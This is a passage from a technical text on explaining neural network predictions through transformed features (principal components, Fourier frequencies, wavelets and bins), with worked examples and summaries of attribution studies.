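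People may like such maps anyway. Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, trained a network to name the LEGO bricks in a picture. When asked which explanation made them trust the network more, 80% of respondents chose Grad-CAM over LIME. It isn't clear that the network deserved this trust. After 40 rounds of training, it got 84.7% of the labels right, but each picture contained at most 10 of 85 types of brick, so answering "absent" for every type would have got at least 88% right.

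Grad-CAM's values also have no fixed total, because the last step discards negative values. A user can compare a segment's sum with those of other segments in the same map, but not with the score. FullGrad, a related method, collects contributions from the gradients and bias terms of every layer. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), FullGrad has a higher resolution than Grad-CAM and its contributions account for the whole output, but it takes more memory and computation and works only on networks with explicit bias terms.

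## Transforms placed in front of the network

Segments, groups of columns and windows of time are sets of raw inputs, so the attribution for each set can be the sum of the attributions for its members. A principal component or a frequency is harder to handle because every raw input contributes to all the components or frequencies. The solution is to use the components or frequencies as the inputs for the explanation method and leave the network unchanged.

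Suppose a transform T turns the raw inputs x into new features w = T(x), and its inverse T⁻¹ turns them back. Then

g(w) = f(T⁻¹(w))

takes the new features as input and makes exactly the same predictions as the network f. T⁻¹ is a mapping back, like LIME's, but it works for any values of the features and is the same for every input. Nobody has to retrain the network, and any method that needs only inputs and outputs can explain g. Gradient methods also work if T⁻¹ is differentiable.

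### Two correlated columns

Suppose f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, where the two columns have the same spread and are strongly correlated. For the row (2, 2), the prediction is 2. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 6 and −4, which look like two strong effects in opposite directions.

The principal components of such columns are w₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, their common level, and w₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the difference between them. Solving for the columns gives x₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and x₂ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2, so

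g(w) = 3(w₁ + w₂)/√2 − 2(w₁ − w₂)/√2 = (w₁ + 5w₂)/√2

The row (2, 2) has w₁ = 4/√2 and w₂ = 0, and the attributions are 2 and 0.

| Row | Prediction | x₁ | x₂ | Common level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 6 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| (2.1, 1.9) | 2.5 | 6.3 | −3.8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1.9, 2.1) | 1.5 | 5.7 | −4.2 | 2 | −0.5 |

The model is five times as sensitive to the difference between the two columns as to their common level. The difference gets small attributions only because the columns are nearly equal in these rows.

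Components also resolve the disagreement between the three bike-rental networks, 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂. When both temperatures were 1, the networks made the same prediction but had different attributions. Attributing the prediction to components gives 2 and 0 for all three. Treating the temperatures as one group also gave 2 for each network, but components show where the networks diverge. If the temperatures are 1.1 and 0.9, the difference between them contributes 0.2 in the first network, nothing in the second and 0.4 in the third.

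For a linear transform, a program can convert attributions it already has. Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, prove that

A(wᵢ) = wᵢ × Σⱼ cⱼᵢ × A(xⱼ) / xⱼ

where A is an attribution and cⱼᵢ is the weight of wᵢ in xⱼ. The formula holds for integrated gradients with a zero baseline, for gradient times input, for LRP's basic rule, and for DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the layers. In the example, 6/2 = 3 and −4/2 = −2, so the common level gets (4/√2) × (3 − 2)/√2 = 2.

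The division fails when a raw input is zero. For the row (2, 0), the raw attributions are 6 and 0. If a program treats 0/0 as 0, the formula gives 3 to each component, whereas integrated gradients on g gives 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Storing the averaged gradients instead of recovering them by division avoids the error.

### Principal components without retraining

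*Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (Brenning, 2021) used this composition to explain a random forest that detects rock glaciers (masses of rock and ice that creep downhill) in the Chilean Andes. The data covered 1,000 locations and had 46 columns, 6 describing the terrain and 40 describing the texture of satellite images. A typical texture column had a correlation of 0.92 with at least one other.

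Brenning computed components for all 46 columns and for the texture columns alone, and preferred the texture-only components because the joint ones somewhat mixed texture with terrain. The first texture component was roughly the average of all the texture columns and measured how striped the surface looked. The second was high where the pattern had no coherent, repeated stripes. The forest's predicted probability of a rock glacier rose with the first component and mostly fell with the second.

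Brenning also measured importance by shuffling one feature at a time and recording the loss of accuracy. Single texture columns scored low because the others still gave the forest much the same information. The first two texture components ranked very high, although the slope of the ground was the most important feature.

A forest trained on components had an accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 80.1% for one trained on the original columns. The loss was small, but Brenning reports that components can reduce accuracy more in other cases. An analyst also often has to explain an existing model without retraining it.

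When components are hard to interpret, Brenning suggests keeping one column and subtracting from every other column the part that it predicts. If the two columns in the example have a correlation of 0.9, the second feature becomes x₂ − 0.9x₁, and the model becomes 1.2x₁ − 2(x₂ − 0.9x₁). For the row (2, 2), x₁ gets 2.4 and the rest of x₂ gets −0.4. If the analyst keeps x₂ instead, it gets 1.4 and the rest of x₁ gets 0.6. The kept column gets credit for everything the two share, so the explanation should include which column the analyst kept.

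In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) took trained image classifiers and added a layer in front of each that turns principal components back into pixels. They then replaced one component at a time with its value from another picture and recorded how much the output changed.

They used these changes to estimate the mean dimension, which is the average number of features in an interaction, weighted by how much of the output's variance the interaction explains. It is 1 for a model that adds up separate functions of its features. On CIFAR-10's small images, it was 2.97 for LeNet-5, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. These figures are approximate because the definition assumes independent features, but they suggest that many interactions remain after the correlations between inputs are removed. A single attribution per component cannot describe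 those interactions.

Goode, Ries and Zollweg (2020), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions for Functional Data*, instead trained networks on the components themselves. Their data were 10,000 simulated light curves of explosions, each with 1,000 time points, and the networks predicted three characteristics of the explosive device. Because the components were the networks' inputs, shuffling them measured their importance directly, without inverting the transform. As with any model trained on aggregated data, the explanations apply only to these networks.

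When a network is trained on only the first few principal components, attributions mapped back to the original columns are approximate, because the reduced transform cannot be fully undone. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* and instead use the components as the starting weights of a network's first layer. The network then takes the original columns as input, so explanation methods apply to them as usual.

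### Frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites a series of N readings as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency k, an amplitude r_k and a phase φ_k, which sets where its peaks fall:

xₙ = (1/√N) × Σ_k r_k cos(2πkn/N + φ_k)

The transform is linear and invertible, so it fits in front of any network that reads a signal.

Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020) introduced TRIM, a general version of the composition, in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*. The user chooses a transform, an attribution method and a mask that selects the transformed features to score, such as a band of frequencies. Singh and colleagues mainly used contextual decomposition, which tracks how much of each layer's output comes from the selected part of the input.

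A ResNet-18 trained on 100,000 simulated maps of how mass is distributed across the sky predicted the density of matter in the universe with an R² of 0.92. The researchers wanted to know whether the network relied on physics or on artefacts of the simulation. The attributions peaked at roughly the scale of galaxy clusters and declined at finer scales, where the simulation loses accuracy. Clusters are very sensitive to the density of matter, so cosmologists would expect them to be informative. This makes it plausible that the network learned physics, but an artefact at the same scale would give the same result.

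TRIM can also use features other than frequencies. Singh and colleagues used a topic model to explain a neural network that detects fake news from word counts with 94.8% accuracy. The topic model describes each article as a mixture of topics, each with its own typical words. Among the articles that the network correctly labelled fake, the topic with the highest average attribution included the words "clinton" and "emails".

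In a simulation, a single frequency determined the class, so the correct explanation was known. TRIM with contextual decomposition failed to rank that frequency first in 0.4% of cases, compared with 3.6% for DeepLIFT, 4.0% for SHAP and 4.2% for integrated gradients. All four methods did well, but this is about the easiest kind of test.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, place two layers in front of the network, one that applies the Fourier transform and one that undoes it. The network still receives the original signal, and LRP passes relevance back one layer further than usual. If Rₙ is the relevance of reading n, frequency k receives

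R_k = Σₙ [ (r_k/√N) cos(2πkn/N + φ_k) / xₙ ] × Rₙ

The fraction is the wave's share of reading n. These shares add up to 1, so the total relevance over all frequencies equals the total over all readings.

To test the method, the researchers trained a small network to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal. In the time domain, relevance was spread almost evenly over the signal. In the frequency domain, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies, or 80% when the signals were noisy. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did equally well, while the gradient alone reached only 51%, or 46% with noise.

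A transform that records both time and frequency gives less precise frequencies. Cutting the signal into ten windows and transforming each one separately reduced the share on the correct frequencies from 94% to 36%, because short windows cannot separate frequencies that are close together.

Two networks classified speakers as male or female, one from the raw sound waves and the other from the strengths of the frequencies, with accuracies of 92% and 98%. Expressing the relevance scores of both networks in the frequency domain made them comparable, and their correlation was only 0.43. The first network used the fundamental frequency of the voice and some of its multiples, while the second relied mostly on the fundamental. An explanation of the second network would therefore have been a poor guide to the first, even though both performed the same task on the same recordings.

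Explaining decisions in terms of frequencies can also reveal that a network relies on the wrong cue. Vielhaben and colleagues added low-frequency noise to every spoken zero in a set of recorded digits and trained a network on the result. The network then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever digit was spoken. In the time domain, the only sign of this was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency domain, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

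Vielhaben and colleagues' result on heartbeats is less certain. A network that sorts heartbeats into five categories had an accuracy of 95.3%, but for 44.3% of the test recordings the largest relevance fell on frequency zero, which is the mean of the signal. They conclude that the network relies on the mean instead of the features that cardiologists use. However, relevance here is measured relative to a signal that is zero throughout, and the mean may account for much of the difference between a recording and that signal. A more direct test would be to add a small constant to every reading and check whether the predicted category changes.

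A user can also change the transformed features and record the network's scores, which requires no gradients. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) does this with wavelets, short wave patterns that describe a picture by position and level of detail. It masks regions of the wavelet transform, maps each result back to a picture and runs the network on it. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) instead computes gradients with respect to the wavelet coefficients, for sounds and three-dimensional scans as well as pictures.

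Grad-CAM does not benefit from a transform in front of the network, because its map never reaches the raw inputs.

### Cross-domain integrated gradients

*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2026) extends integrated gradients to any invertible and differentiable transform, including those with complex-valued features. The method averages the gradient of g along a straight line from the transformed baseline to the transformed input. The attributions still add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline.

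If the transform is linear, a straight line between two sets of features is also a straight line between the two raw inputs, so the attributions are weighted sums of ordinary averaged gradients. For the Fourier transform, this is equivalent to adding a virtual inspection layer to integrated gradients. If the transform is not linear, the line becomes a curve in the raw inputs, so the network receives different intermediate inputs and the program has to compute the attributions again.

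Kechris and colleagues explained a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. In one reading, where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the attributions were highest at the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, where the estimate was off by about 27 beats per minute, they were highest at frequencies unrelated to the heart, such as those that arm movements cause.

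Removing the highest-ranked 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average. Removing the highest-ranked 3% of time points changed it by 10, and removing random frequencies changed it by 9. The gap between frequencies and time points is little evidence of which explanation is better, because a pulse consists of a few frequencies and removing them destroys most of the signal, while 3% of the time points contain only a small part of it. Vielhaben and colleagues also warn that removing frequencies and removing time points create different artefacts. The gap between the top frequencies and random ones is better evidence, although ranking frequencies by amplitude alone might also do well.

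For a network that detects epileptic seizures, the researchers used independent component analysis, which separates signals from scalp electrodes into sources such as seizure activity and muscle movement. Keeping only the source with the highest attribution changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for keeping only a random source. Removing the top source changed it by 0.18, compared with 0.01 for removing a random one.

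*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) uses virtual inspection layers to explain patterns inside a network instead of single predictions. It groups similar internal activations and traces each group back to the frequencies that produce it. For networks that diagnose faulty bearings, these frequencies included the ones engineers inspect for each type of fault.

### Dependence, meaning and the remainder

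Decorrelated features make it safer to replace one feature at a time. In the bike-rental data, changing the common level moves both temperatures together, so KernelSHAP no longer pairs a hot day with a freezing felt temperature. However, uncorrelated components can still depend on each other unless, as Brenning notes, the data follow a joint normal distribution. For example, points on a circle of radius 1 have uncorrelated coordinates, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is well outside the circle.

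A component may also have no plain meaning, in which case a reader learns very little from its attribution. In Goode and colleagues' light curves, the first component was a weighted average over the whole curve, and the second contrasted the early part with the rest. The third and fourth were harder to interpret, yet the networks used them for some predictions.

A meaningless choice of features can produce an attractive explanation. For the model 3x₁ − 2x₂, an analyst could define the first feature as 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the second as x₂. The first feature would then get all the attribution for every row, but the explanation would only restate the model. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice of transform can produce clean-looking but misleading maps.

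*Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (Ha, Singh and colleagues, 2021) adjusts a wavelet transform until a few coefficients receive most of the attribution. It also penalises transforms that violate the mathematical conditions for a wavelet, which prevents features like 3x₁ − 2x₂.

A network may depend on components that explain little of the variance, which analysts often drop. In Goode and colleagues' data, the first component explained 94% of the variance, yet the second was the most important for predicting one of the three characteristics. They therefore trained their networks on all 1,000 components.

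If an analyst keeps only the common level of the row (2.1, 1.9), mapping it back gives (2, 2) and a prediction of 2 instead of 2.5. Ha and colleagues avoid this loss by storing the remainder r = x − T⁻¹(w) and explaining f(T⁻¹(w) + r), which equals the original prediction. But if r, here (0.1, −0.1), stays fixed, it contributes 0.5 even when the common level is zero, and the explanation doesn't attribute that amount to any feature.

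The solution is to treat the remainder r as another feature. The input becomes T⁻¹(w) + t × r, where t goes from 0 to 1, and t gets an attribution like the other features. The common level then gets 2 and the remainder gets 0.5. An explanation with ten components needs an eleventh entry for the remainder, and a large value there means the network uses something the ten components leave out. Topics also need this entry, because a mixture of topics cannot reproduce an article's exact word counts.

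The opposite problem arises when there are more features than raw inputs. Shama and colleagues attribute the predictions of EEG networks to sources across the brain, which usually outnumber the electrodes. Many patterns of sources would produce the same readings, so a program has to choose one, and the attributions depend on that choice. In simulations, the method recovered the correct frequencies almost perfectly but located sources with only 69.2% accuracy. In patients with epilepsy, it located the region where the seizure began with 50% accuracy. These figures also include errors by the networks and the attribution methods, but they are consistent with the frequency transform having an exact inverse while the sources have to be estimated.

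### Why gradients stop at bins

A bin has no inverse. Suppose an age bin runs from 36 to 48, and b is 1 for ages inside it and 0 for all others. Finding the gradient for b with the chain rule requires the rate at which age changes with b. That rate doesn't exist, because b = 1 fits both 37 and 47, so g(b) has no definite value until someone chooses an age. LRP fails for the same reason, since it requires knowing how much b contributed to the age. Kechris and colleagues exclude transforms without an inverse from their guarantees.

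A transform in the other direction, from raw ages to bins, does not help. If a program replaces each age with the middle of its bin before it enters the network, small changes in age do not affect the output. So the gradient with respect to the original age is zero for every customer whose age is not exactly on a bin edge, however much the network relies on age.

The simplest workaround is to compute the attribution of the whole column and label it with the bin. This works with any gradient method, but the attribution is relative to a baseline age, not to the other bins. Suppose a network's output rises smoothly but steeply from 0 to 1 around age 42, and the baseline is 30. Integrated gradients gives about 0 for a customer aged 37 and about 1 for one aged 47, both with the label "age between 36 and 48". In the earlier example with a threshold at 42, LIME gave both customers +0.17. The labelled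 attributions describe each customer better, but they are not properties of the bin.

Averaging the labelled attributions over everyone in a bin brings them closer to LIME's coefficients. For the model f = 2x with x spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a baseline of 0.5, the averages in the four quartile bins are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Multiplying them by 4/3 gives LIME's coefficients of −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The factor arises because LIME compares each bin with the other three instead of with the overall average. For networks in which age interacts with other columns, the averages and LIME's coefficients can differ by more than a constant factor.

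Soft bins restore the gradient by letting a value belong partly to two bins. With bin centres at 30, 42 and 54, an age of 37 belongs 5/12 to the first bin and 7/12 to the second. The inverse weights the bin centres by these fractions and adds them, which now recovers the age exactly (30 × 5/12 + 42 × 7/12 = 37), and gradients and relevance can pass through it.

Soft bins divide a column's attribution without adding any information about how the network treats the two ranges. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the first bin 12.5/37 of the attribution for age, or 34%, and the second bin the other 66%. LRP's basic rule gives the same split. These shares are the same for every network, because both bins affect the output only through a single number, the age. A different network, trained on the soft bins, could treat them separately.

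Of these workarounds, only a surrogate compares the bins themselves. It needs no gradient or unique inverse because it uses only the network's scores for sampled rows and the bins those rows fall into. However, its coefficients depend on the sampling and may not add up to the network's output. Gradients can still help to choose the bins. For example, a steep gradient around age 42 would be a reason to put a bin edge there.
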